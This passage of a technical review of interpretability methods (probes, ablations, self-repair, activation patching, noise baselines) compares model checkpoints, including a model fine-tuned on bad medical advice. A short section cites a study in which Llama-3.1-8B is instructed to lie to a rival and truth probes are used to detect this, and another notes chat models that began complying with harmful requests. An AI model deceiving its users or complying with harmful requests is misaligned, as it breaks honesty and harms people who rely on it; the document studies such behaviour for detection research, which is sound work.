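The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The model does use what the probe found. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and the most effective set of features in the table came from combining the probe's weights with the activations. The study is good evidence that a probe's weights alone don't identify which features drive the output. It covers one layer of one model, and it doesn't show that truth probes in general detect information the model doesn't use.

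### Wrong answers with the right one inside

In other recent work, a model fails at a task while a probe on its activations succeeds, as in the toy network after change C. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only cases where a model had answered incorrectly. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, tested five models that take spoken input. The models chose a speaker's emotion correctly from four options 47.4% of the time on average, while linear probes on the activations that produced the answer were right 75.2% of the time. They then paired recordings of the same person saying the same words with different emotions and copied parts of the activations from one recording to the other.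 Copying the directions that the output step uses to score the options changed the answer more often than copying random directions did, by 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points. Copying directions outside these, selected because they carried emotion, never added more than 2.1 points. The activations contained information about emotion, but it was mostly outside the directions that the output step uses.

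### When probe accuracy changes after training

The same problem applies to differences between checkpoints. When Merchant and colleagues trained BERT on parsing, the probe score for relations between entities fell. The parser could have lost information it used or, as with the deletion of u, information it never used. Gains are just as ambiguous, because training may make a property easier to read as a by-product. If fine-tuning added the product of u and v as a third coordinate in the toy network's hidden state, a linear probe for the product would go from useless to perfect, but every output would stay the same.

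A probe's accuracy can stay steady even when the model's behaviour changes. Cao and colleagues' probes could still identify harmful requests in chat models that had begun to comply with them. The probe's scores can also shift without changing its accuracy. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes 30 models fine-tuned to adopt personas. New truth probes were about 96% accurate in these models, the same as in the original model, but the original probe's average score on a large set of test statements fell from −0.89 to −1.24 after fine-tuning.

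To find out whether training changed what a model uses, a researcher can remove the same information from the model before and after training and compare the effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* for models trained on images as well as text. They found the direction that separates a model's activations for text from those for images, and removed it while the model answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following directions described in words fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6.

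They argue that training on images introduced this dependence in Chameleon, because removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, had little effect. But Chameleon was trained from scratch, so a direction found in it may not mean anything in LLaMA. The Qwen3 models allow a better comparison, since the version that handles images was developed from the text-only one. In the text-only model, removing the direction hurt tasks that invite a mental picture about 34 points more than logic tasks. In the version trained on images, the difference was 30 points. By this measure, training on images did not increase the dependence, although removing the direction no longer hurt other tasks, as it had by about five points in the text-only model.

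The same study includes a direction that was readable but whose removal had no selective effect. The direction was in BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, and was associated with interpreting them. A probe on it was 73% accurate, but removing the direction did not hurt spatial tasks more than logic tasks.

### What readability is still good for

Defenders of probing can answer that readable information matters even if the model currently ignores it, because the model may use it after further training or with a different prompt. In the toy network, for example, retraining the readout alone would restore full accuracy after change C but would not help after change B. A probe distinguishes these two kinds of damage, while the network's accuracy is 50% after both. Ravichander and colleagues accept this use of probes when someone goes on to build another system on the representation.

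Peng and Nuchged showed that some unused information is easy to recover. Without any labels, they estimated which options each speech model favoured regardless of the recording and adjusted the scores to compensate. This raised accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by 1.0 to 13.9 points. The adjustment can't recover emotion information that never enters the option scores, so they propose further training for that. They say their explanation would be supported if this training shrank the gap between probe and answer, and if copying the previously ignored directions began to change the answers.

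A claim about availability needs a test like this, because otherwise almost any readable property could count as important on the grounds that some future training might use it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes a related distinction between the information that matters for a network's current output and the information that matters for how it responds to further training. Two checkpoints could therefore behave identically now but differ after further training.

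Researchers can also combine probes with interventions, because a linear probe supplies a direction they can intervene on. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) did this for 29 grammatical tasks in *CausalGym*. In one, a model must continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They took the model's activations for one sentence, replaced the component along the probe's direction with its value from the other sentence, and measured how far the odds moved towards the other verb. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the average effect was 3.42 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. Directions optimised to change the output scored 9.95, but optimising them this way can also force a model into arbitrary answers. After the researchers corrected for this, the probe scored higher, at 3.79 compared with 2.48.

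Probe directions often have some influence, at least for simple grammatical contrasts, but the amount varies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations such as which category a word belongs to were linearly readable in four models. The directions also had a fairly strong influence on the predicted words in the Llama models, but often had little in Qwen3 14B.

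How a researcher trains a probe also affects whether it finds a direction the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary linear probes with probes whose training penalised large weights. In Llama-2-7B, intervening with the ordinary probe worked no better than not intervening, while the penalised probe roughly halved the error in the intended effect. The ordinary probe also did badly on new data there, which would have revealed the problem. In a second test case, the ordinary probe read the property about ten times more precisely than the penalised probe, even on new data, but intervening with it had virtually no effect on the output. The most accurate probe can therefore pick out a direction the model doesn't use.

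Probes can help to explain the result of an intervention. In the counting model, copying the square's token changed the answer, but this alone doesn't show whether the token held the total count or only some intermediate signal that later layers turned into a count. Huang and Chang's probes made an exact count unlikely, and further patching supported this. When they copied the rectangle's token from a picture of three shapes into a picture of the rectangle alone, the answer rose from one to two but never reached three.

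### Do changes in probe accuracy predict changes in behaviour?

The refusal study by Cao and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Probe scores taken at the last token before the reply closely followed the change in compliance, but scores taken at the end of the request hardly changed. A researcher who chose the token after seeing the behaviour could therefore have reported either result.

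A convincing study would fix the properties, layers and token positions in advance. It would fine-tune one base model in many ways, train new probes on every version, and test whether changes in probe scores predict changes in performance on tasks that need each property. The probe scores should also predict performance changes better than simpler measures do, such as the size of the change in geometry or the change in the score of an unrelated probe, for example one for request length.

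Some of the fine-tuning runs would imitate change C by freezing every layer up to the one with the probe. Probe scores then can't change, so a probe at that layer would miss any change in behaviour. In the remaining runs, the researcher would restore the base model's activations along the probe's direction and see whether the old behaviour returned. If probe scores predicted behaviour and restoring the activations brought the old behaviour back, a developer could use probes as a quick first check on an update. If the scores predicted behaviour but restoring the activations did nothing, probes could still flag similar updates, but they would not identify the cause. If the scores didn't predict behaviour, a change in probe accuracy would be evidence only about what a future readout might recover.

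## Does the damage from an ablation measure importance?

Researchers usually conclude that whatever they ablated mattered if performance falls, and that it did not matter if performance holds. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed what the researchers meant to remove and disturbed nothing else, and either assumption can be wrong.

### Deleting a direction without deleting the information

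A common way to test whether a model uses a property is to train a probe for it, delete the direction the probe reads, and measure how much worse the model does. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, also trained a new probe on the activations left after the deletion.

Jiang's main models were small four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. Each learned one of three tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, or how many brackets are currently open. Jiang trained each combination of design and task with four random seeds, for 60 runs in total. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Some tasks have more than two answers, so their probes read several directions, and new probes still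 recovered the accuracy after Jiang deleted all of those directions.

Jiang explains this with an example in which the hidden state stores the target twice. Let the target y be +1 or −1, let the hidden state be (y, y), and suppose the probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The effect on the network depends on which copy it uses.

| What the network reads | Network's accuracy after the deletion | New probe's accuracy |
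|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 50% | 100% |
| Second coordinate | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of the two | 100% | 100% |

The network needs y in all three cases, but its accuracy falls only in the first. That fall shows that the network relied on one particular copy of y. The layer still contains y, because a readout retrained on the second coordinate would work perfectly.

Jiang concludes that neither a large nor a small drop shows whether a model needed the target information. That is right, but a large drop can still show that the model uses the deleted direction, provided that deleting comparable random directions does little harm. In Jiang's runs, deleting random directions with about the same variance caused a relative accuracy loss of at most 0.004, where 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to guessing.

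The example depends on the probe giving no weight to the second copy. A probe that penalises large weights would divide its weight equally between two identical copies, and deleting its direction would remove both. But copies in a real network are unlikely to be identical. Suppose the hidden state is (y, 2y). Like many researchers, Jiang rescales the units to equal variance before training a probe. Converted back to the original units, the probe's direction is proportional to (2, 1), and deleting it leaves (−0.6y, 1.2y), from which a new probe can easily read y.

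### What it costs to erase more

To remove the information itself, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, the procedure from amnesic probing that keeps deleting directions until new linear probes fail. Jiang compared the resulting damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. The figures are averages over four seeds.

| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy afterwards (guessing) | Relative loss | Relative loss, random directions |
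|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 65.6% (50%) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Order of objects, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 19.4% (16.7%) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Open brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 31.4% (9.1%) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 53.8% (50%) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 63.5% (50%) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Open brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 42.0% (9.1%) | 0.92 | 0.42 |

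Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the same tasks. Across the two models and two tasks, only 4 of 16 runs erased enough to reduce the probe to guessing before reaching the limit of 256 directions. The losses also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

On brackets, deleting 100 of the 128 directions does a lot of damage whichever ones are chosen. The comparison is much clearer when only 32 are deleted, because the damage is then 0.83 for the probes' directions and 0.04 for random ones.

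For the small models on parity and object order, erasure caused damage of between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations, while deleting the probe's single direction caused at most 4.9%. A control experiment in the same paper found larger single-direction losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the contrast may depend on the setup. Jiang concludes that the models rely heavily on these representations, although single-direction ablation had made them look irrelevant.

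But in most of these ten combinations, the tested layer was the last of four. Normally only a rescaling step and a linear output follow the last layer, and a linear output can't use information that no linear probe can read, so a large loss from erasure there is unsurprising. The result is more useful as a test of single-direction ablation, because the model must have been using this information at its last layer, yet deleting the probe's direction often did almost no damage.

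One Mamba run on parity is harder to explain. After 23 deletions in the last layer, a new probe was 51.4% accurate, barely better than guessing, but the model performed as well as before. If the model's output step was linear, the answer could still be read linearly from activations where the new probe had failed. Most likely, the probe's training missed a usable direction, so a failed probe doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

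### Layers that are readable and layers that are fragile

Jiang also compared layers of the pretrained models on the bracket task. The table shows the layer where the probe was most accurate and the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
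| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

In all three models, the best layer for probing was several layers above the most fragile one. But the probes were so accurate in many layers that the choice of a best layer is partly arbitrary. Pythia-160M's probe was close to its maximum from layer 6 upwards. Elsewhere, Jiang breaks such near-ties by taking the lowest layer within half a point of the best. By that rule, Pythia-160M's best layer for probing falls between 6 and 10, depending on the seed, and may be no higher than its most fragile layer, layer 7. On parity, layer 11 was both the best layer for probing and the most fragile in Pythia-160M.

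Mamba's top layers are the clearest case of a small loss from ablation being misleading. Deleting the probe's direction at layer 23 did little damage. But when Jiang replaced the activations at one token in layer 22 with those from a run with a different right answer, the model's score for that answer moved 98.4% of the way to its value in the other run. The state at that token therefore almost determined the output.

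### Redundancy and self-repair

When a network adds two copies of y together, deleting either copy alone does not reduce accuracy. A researcher who ablates them one at a time will conclude that neither is important, but deleting both reduces accuracy to 50%.

Other parts of a network can also respond to an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model and 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. They also measured the total effect, which is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

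In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the later layers lose an input too. In two examples where an attention layer was ablated, attention layer 20 began to contribute more. Some later layers that normally lower the score of the preferred word also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that directly added 1.0 to the score would appear to add only about 0.3.

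Some researchers had attributed such backups to dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and so might make the network able to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, which rules it out as a general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial and very uneven. For the same head, it might be negligible on one token but exceed the damage on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

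Part of the effect involves no backup component at all. Before the output step, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S′ is the new value, and no other component responds, the score of the right word changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · (original score) + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect).

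Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that much of the apparent repair was present before the ablation. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

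A true backup would do nothing until the signal had dropped far enough, then switch on. Instead, the contributions mostly changed along a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the later component's contribution to the right answer and λ is the strength of the signal, from +1 in the normal model through 0 for no signal to −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The constants "own" and γ are fixed for each component. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero. For 52 of those it was negative, meaning that the component works against the signal in the normal model and stops doing so when the signal disappears. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted contributions at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

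This affects how to interpret a small loss. If a later component always cancels 70% of what a head adds, the head's net contribution is small and the ablation measured it correctly. If an idle component takes over only after the ablation, the result understates the head's contribution in the intact model. The straight lines support the first explanation, but only for one kind of question with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components for their connection with words such as "true" and "false".

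Self-repair complicates comparisons between checkpoints. If removing a head lowers the score by two points before fine-tuning and ten points afterwards, the head may be contributing more, or fine-tuning may have weakened the components that compensated for its removal. Measuring the head's direct effect in both checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

Self-repair is less of a problem for finding the main components behind a behaviour. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. Borderline components are easier to misclassify than these.

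### The choice of replacement value

The value that replaces an activation can add a signal as well as remove one. If a neuron's value is 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones, setting it to zero on a true statement moves it past 2, its usual value for a false statement. On a false statement, zero is further from 6 than 2 is, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. Replacing the value with the average, 4, removes the distinction in both cases.

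Ahmad and colleagues express this with their scale of signal strength. A replacement value v gives

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's values for the two statements, and Δ is its value for the opposite statement minus its value for the current one. In the example, zeroing gives −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. Averages over a whole dataset can cause similar trouble. If a neuron's values for a particular pair of statements are close together, even a small distance between the dataset average and their midpoint gives a large λ.

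An ablation can also harm performance by producing activations that no input would cause, which later layers were never trained to handle. This may be why the robot-control model X-VLA failed every task when Grant and colleagues zeroed any one of its layers. Replacing one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on another input would test this.

Rushing and Nanda compared replacement values for the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. Replacing the output with zeros shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, using the average output did so on 98.75% of them, and using values from other text did so on 90.66%. In another example from that layer, zeroing a head sometimes raised the score of the right word, even though the head had been increasing that score. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros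 or holding the normalisation step fixed.

### Patches that use a dormant pathway

A patch limited to one direction can change a model's output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is always zero, so it would affect the output only if something changed its value.

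Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. Copying only the third unit, which normally carries the signal, would also have changed the output to 5. The patch works because it uses the variation in the first unit to set the second unit to a value it never has in normal use.

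Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, hoping to make the model prefer the wrong name. They trained one direction for this in an MLP layer, which processes each token separately, and another in the residual stream. The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations can't affect the layer's output.

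| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the next computation | 127.5% | 63.1% |

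Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. They conclude that the direction in the MLP layer is an illusion and the one in the residual stream is genuine.

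Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test. They apply the test to the copying network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues believe genuinely carries the signal. They calculate that the patched output reaches 1.8 instead of 5 when they keep only the part of the unit's direction that can affect the output, so this direction would fail the test too.

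Their figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions here, which supports the objection in a different form. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this small network, since rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles. They argue that real models are different, because such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

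Wu and colleagues also seem too dismissive when they interpret the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find anything relevant. The model initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in its preference would reduce this to roughly 6 to 1. Several components share this task, so a single one can have a substantial effect without flipping many answers. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may simply have found a direction that produces one answer.

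The two groups agree that directions like the one in the MLP layer exist. Wu and colleagues consider them facts about a network's geometry that a good method ought to find. For judging importance, the comparison with the whole layer is more useful. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching everything in the layer has none, the layer probably doesn't supply that signal in normal use. The layer could instead contain two pathways that always cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common.

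### Where a behaviour is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues examined the related assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where a model stores it. They compared the success of edits with the results of causal tracing, a form of activation patching. According to Jiang's summary, the location that tracing gave for a fact did not indicate which layer was best to edit.

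Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for why edits can work in weights that don't seem to contain the fact. A common type of edit replaces a weight matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are lists of numbers. For an activation k, the layer's output becomes

Wk + a(b · k).

If b matches the activation for "Eiffel Tower", the layer now adds the vector a to its output whenever the text mentions the Eiffel Tower. With a suitable a, the model may answer "Rome" even if W had nothing to do with the tower's location before the edit.

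Repairs have the same problem, as the toy network shows. Change C made the readout take u instead of v. A developer could restore full accuracy by swapping the two coordinates of the hidden state, even though Change C didn't alter the hidden layer. So a successful repair in one layer doesn't show that the update damaged that layer.

### Controls for ablation experiments

Even the deletion of a single direction needs to be compared with matched random deletions, which Elazar and colleagues also used in amnesic probing. In Mamba-130M on parity, Jiang found that deleting the probe's direction did no more damage than deleting a random one in 22 of 24 layers. Matching the variance of the deleted directions also helps. At the last layer of that model, the probe's direction had about as much variance as a random direction, so the loss of 0.02% from deleting it is weak evidence about whether the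 model uses parity.

Training a new probe after the ablation tests whether the information has gone, but the new probe may detect something else that matches the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a serious example of this problem. Llama-3.1-8B had instructions to tell an ally a secret bit and to tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can learn to detect either.

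For one version of the instructions, Jayabahu compared a newly trained probe with a probe trained under different instructions. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth, and the other probe had 0.986. The remedy is to train on examples where the possible labels disagree. In an ablation experiment, those examples would make it clearer whether the recovered information was what the researcher had tried to remove.

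A small effect is more convincing if the researcher also runs a positive control, an intervention at the same place that is certain to have a large effect. For instance, copying the full state at the last layer from another run should reproduce that run's output. Jiang did this in Mamba-130M and recovered 100% of the difference.

Such a check can expose errors in the software. A Mamba block returns its own output separately from the running total, and a researcher who records only the total gets activations from one block too early. Jiang reports that the pretrained Mamba model once seemed to have no fragile layer, because the probe and the ablation used different activations. After Jiang corrected this, the largest loss was the 46.3% on the bracket task.

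Researchers can check whether the result depends on the replacement value by repeating the ablation with zero, the component's average value and its values on several other inputs. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that results varied a lot between individual replacements. When the inputs come in pairs with opposite answers, researchers can also vary the strength of the signal in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did, and stay within the model's normal range of values. A drop in performance that appears only outside that range is weak evidence that the component matters in ordinary use.

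### Information that linear probes cannot read

All these erasures are defined by linear probes. If the hidden state is (u, uv), linear probes can't detect v, so the procedure would stop without deleting anything. A readout that multiplied the two coordinates would still give the right answer every time. A researcher who saw failed probes and unchanged performance might wrongly conclude that the network didn't need v.

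Jiang trained nonlinear probes on the intact activations and found that they beat linear ones by at most 0.75 points at the main layers tested. The difference was larger in some earlier layers, about six points for the small Mamba model on brackets. These results show that linear probes could recover most of the information before the erasure, but they don't show how much a nonlinear probe could recover afterwards. Training nonlinear probes on the erased activations would test that better.

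Even that test would cover only the kinds of probe the researcher tried. Jiang cites later work in which Ravfogel and colleagues erased information so that one kind of nonlinear probe could not recover it, but another kind still could. No known method removes every nonlinear trace of a property while leaving the rest of a representation intact.

If performance holds after a linear erasure, the model may still be using a nonlinear version of the information, so the result doesn't show that the information is unimportant. If performance falls much further than it does after matched random deletions, the model needed something in the deleted directions, regardless of what remains elsewhere. It may not have needed the property the researcher had in mind, because the same directions can carry other information that the model uses.

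## Choosing and combining the tools

A researcher comparing two checkpoints rarely has the resources to apply every method to every layer. Ablation has three rows in the table because removal, freezing and patching test different things about the same layer.

| Tool | Question it answers | Labels needed | Cost | What it can miss | What it can falsely flag | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
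| Similarity analysis (RSA, CKA) | Has the arrangement of the inputs changed at this layer? | None | One run of each checkpoint over the inputs | Changes in low-variance directions or in the readout | Rescaling, outliers, loss of unused information | The geometry changed more than retraining alone would change it |
| Probing | How well can a simple classifier read this property here? | Labels for every property | One run of each checkpoint, then a small classifier per layer and property | Properties nobody named, changes in the readout | Gains or losses of information the model never uses | This type of probe reads the property better or worse than before |
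| Removal | Does the model depend on this component now? | A behavioural score | One evaluation per component | Components with backups | Components that were already essential before training, damage from unnatural activations | The finished model needs this component |
| Freezing | Did this layer have to change? | The training data and a behavioural score | One training run per set of layers | Changes the finished model relies on but training could have avoided | Losses that arise because too few layers remain free | Training can, or cannot, produce the behaviour without changing this layer |
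| Cross-checkpoint patching | Do base activations here bring back the old behaviour? | A behavioural score | One evaluation per layer and direction, with both models running | Changes spread beyond the patch | Layers that only pass on earlier changes, mismatched halves | The activations at this point carry the difference in behaviour |

The tools require very different amounts of work. For a 40-layer model, running each checkpoint once is enough to calculate CKA at every layer. Probing every layer for ten properties requires training 400 classifiers per checkpoint, and labels for each property. Patching every layer in both directions on 93 prompts requires generating 7,440 responses, and freezing each layer in turn requires 40 training runs.

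Similarity analysis is the broadest tool, but it can miss differences that a more specific test would find. For the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues trained BERT models on film reviews containing an artificial clue, which indicated the correct answer more reliably for some models than for others. They checked whether similarity scores could separate the groups of models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, linear CKA scored 0.38 and the best of the 24 measures scored 0.64, although CKA scored 1 on the same test with the image classifier ResNet18. A probe for the clue might well have worked better on BERT, but a researcher would have needed to suspect the clue was there to test for it.

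Probing gives more specific results than representational similarity analysis but covers less of what a network represents. Ablation is even narrower, because each result concerns one component and one behaviour, but it is the only one of the three methods that can show whether a component causally affects behaviour.

### Which inputs to test

The inputs should include cases where the behaviour shifted and similar cases where it didn't. For a medical chatbot, these could be urgent and minor symptoms. A change that appears equally in both is less likely to explain the shift. The inputs should also include a broad sample of other text, which may reveal a change that nobody expected. Zhao and colleagues, for example, compared checkpoints on general-knowledge questions, maths problems, Wikipedia text and instructions. General text alone is not enough, since BERT changed much more on text from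 its fine-tuning tasks than on general text.

The wording of a prompt can affect the result almost as much as training does. Laubrock measured how well models' answers separated human texts from AI texts before and after post-training, in 18 combinations of model and text type. The score fell in 14 combinations with the original prompt, but in only eight did it fall with all three prompts tested. Moving the question in front of the text changed the measured effect of post-training by 0.30 on average, while the average size of the effect was 0.43.

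A probe's accuracy also depends on the type of text. Laubrock trained probes to detect AI writing in newspaper articles, then applied them to chat messages. In the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, the probes tended to rate human-written messages as more likely to be AI-written than the messages that were. A researcher should therefore train and test probes on the kind of text in which the behaviour changed.

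### Noise floors and placebo models

If a developer repeats a fine-tuning run with a different random seed, every tool will measure some difference between the two models. That difference is the noise floor, and a change between checkpoints that doesn't exceed it needs no special explanation. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), a study of the structure of weight changes, cautions that two seeds give only a rough idea of the variation between runs. Five runs would provide ten pairs to compare, enough to see how much the differences vary.

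To tell whether a change comes from the content of the training data or from fine-tuning in general, the developer needs a placebo model, which starts from the same base checkpoint and receives similar training without the suspect content. Repeating the run can't separate the two causes. Easier baselines, such as a matrix of random numbers, can mislead. In *Rank Measures*, even the difference between two unrelated checkpoints had more structure than a random matrix.

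It may be impossible to match a control run to the main run in every respect. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* describes two control runs on computer code. One used the same number of tokens as the main run but 2.6 to 2.7 times fewer training steps, while the other used the same number of steps but 2.5 to 2.7 times more tokens. The two control runs changed the model in different ways.

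One solution is to use several controls. Laubrock compared a model trained on correctly labelled news texts with three others: one trained on the same texts with random labels, one trained on them with an unrelated yes-or-no question, and one given no extra texts. These comparisons separate the effect of correct labels from the effect of practising the format.

Ciaperoni and colleagues describe a case in which a placebo model removed the grounds for concluding that bad medical advice had made a fine-tuned model insensitive to a warning. They added the words "but it's probably something serious" to 93 descriptions of urgent symptoms. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then recommended urgent care more often, with a 95% interval for the rise of 2.2 to 17.2 points. In a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the rate only went from 2.2% to 3.2%. But the placebo model, which was fine-tuned on creative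 writing, didn't respond significantly either, and the test couldn't distinguish the two fine-tuned models. The placebo's interval, from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 12.9, overlaps the base model's, so the experiment doesn't prove that fine-tuning on any data would have had this effect.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes another baseline for similarity scores, which involves shuffling one model's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's and recalculating the score many times. A real score that doesn't clearly exceed the shuffled ones becomes 0, and a perfect match stays at 1. This corrects for the effects of a network's width and depth, which is useful for comparing separately trained models. But two checkpoints of one model will nearly always score far above the shuffled ones, so this baseline won't show whether fine-tuning changed the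 model more than usual.

### A medical model that stopped recommending urgent care

Ciaperoni and colleagues provide the most complete example of combining the tools. They trained a model on bad medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged timely action. Their placebo model started from the same base model, the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, and used the same training settings, but learned from correct advice. They scored responses to the 93 urgent cases by searching for phrases that recommended urgent care, allowing for negations.

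| Model | Urgent care recommended |
|---|---|
| Base | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 10.8% |
| Placebo, fine-tuned on correct advice | 36.6% |
| Bad-advice model with base activations at layer 22 | 22.6% |
| Bad-advice model with base activations at layer 3 | 7.5% |
| Base model with bad-advice activations at layer 22 | 10.8% |
| Placebo with base activations at layer 22 | 28.0% |

The first three rows show the behavioural shift. The bad-advice model was 18.3 points below the base model and 25.8 points below the placebo (interval 14.0 to 37.6). The comparison with the base model measures the update's effect on users, and the comparison with the placebo shows that the bad advice caused the shift, rather than medical fine-tuning in general. Across three seeds, the bad-advice models recommended urgent care in 8.6% to 10.8% of cases.

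CKA then located the change in geometry in the last three layers, with the largest difference at layer 22, the third from the end. The early layers had hardly changed. Paraphrasing the prompts or changing the training seed gave almost the same profile, with correlations of 0.99, so the location was reliable. But CKA could not show that the change there mattered for the advice. A CKA profile for the placebo would have shown whether training on good advice changes the same layers.

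Patching tested whether the change mattered for behaviour. Restoring the base activations at layer 22 as the model wrote its response raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points (interval 2.2 to 20.4), a net gain of 11 prompts out of 93. The reverse patch lowered the base model's rate by 18.3 points, as much as the original shift. Together, these results are good evidence that the activations at layer 22 carry the difference in behaviour.

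They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning produced the difference there. A full patch also undoes every change below it, and the early patch had no significant effect, so the difference could have come from any layer from 4 to 22. Sharma and Trivedi patched two larger Qwen2.5 models, also fine-tuned on bad medical advice, at many depths. Both returned to roughly the base model's behaviour once the patch was 30% to 40% of the way up. If the small model is similar, a patch at layer 10 might have worked as well as the one at layer 22.

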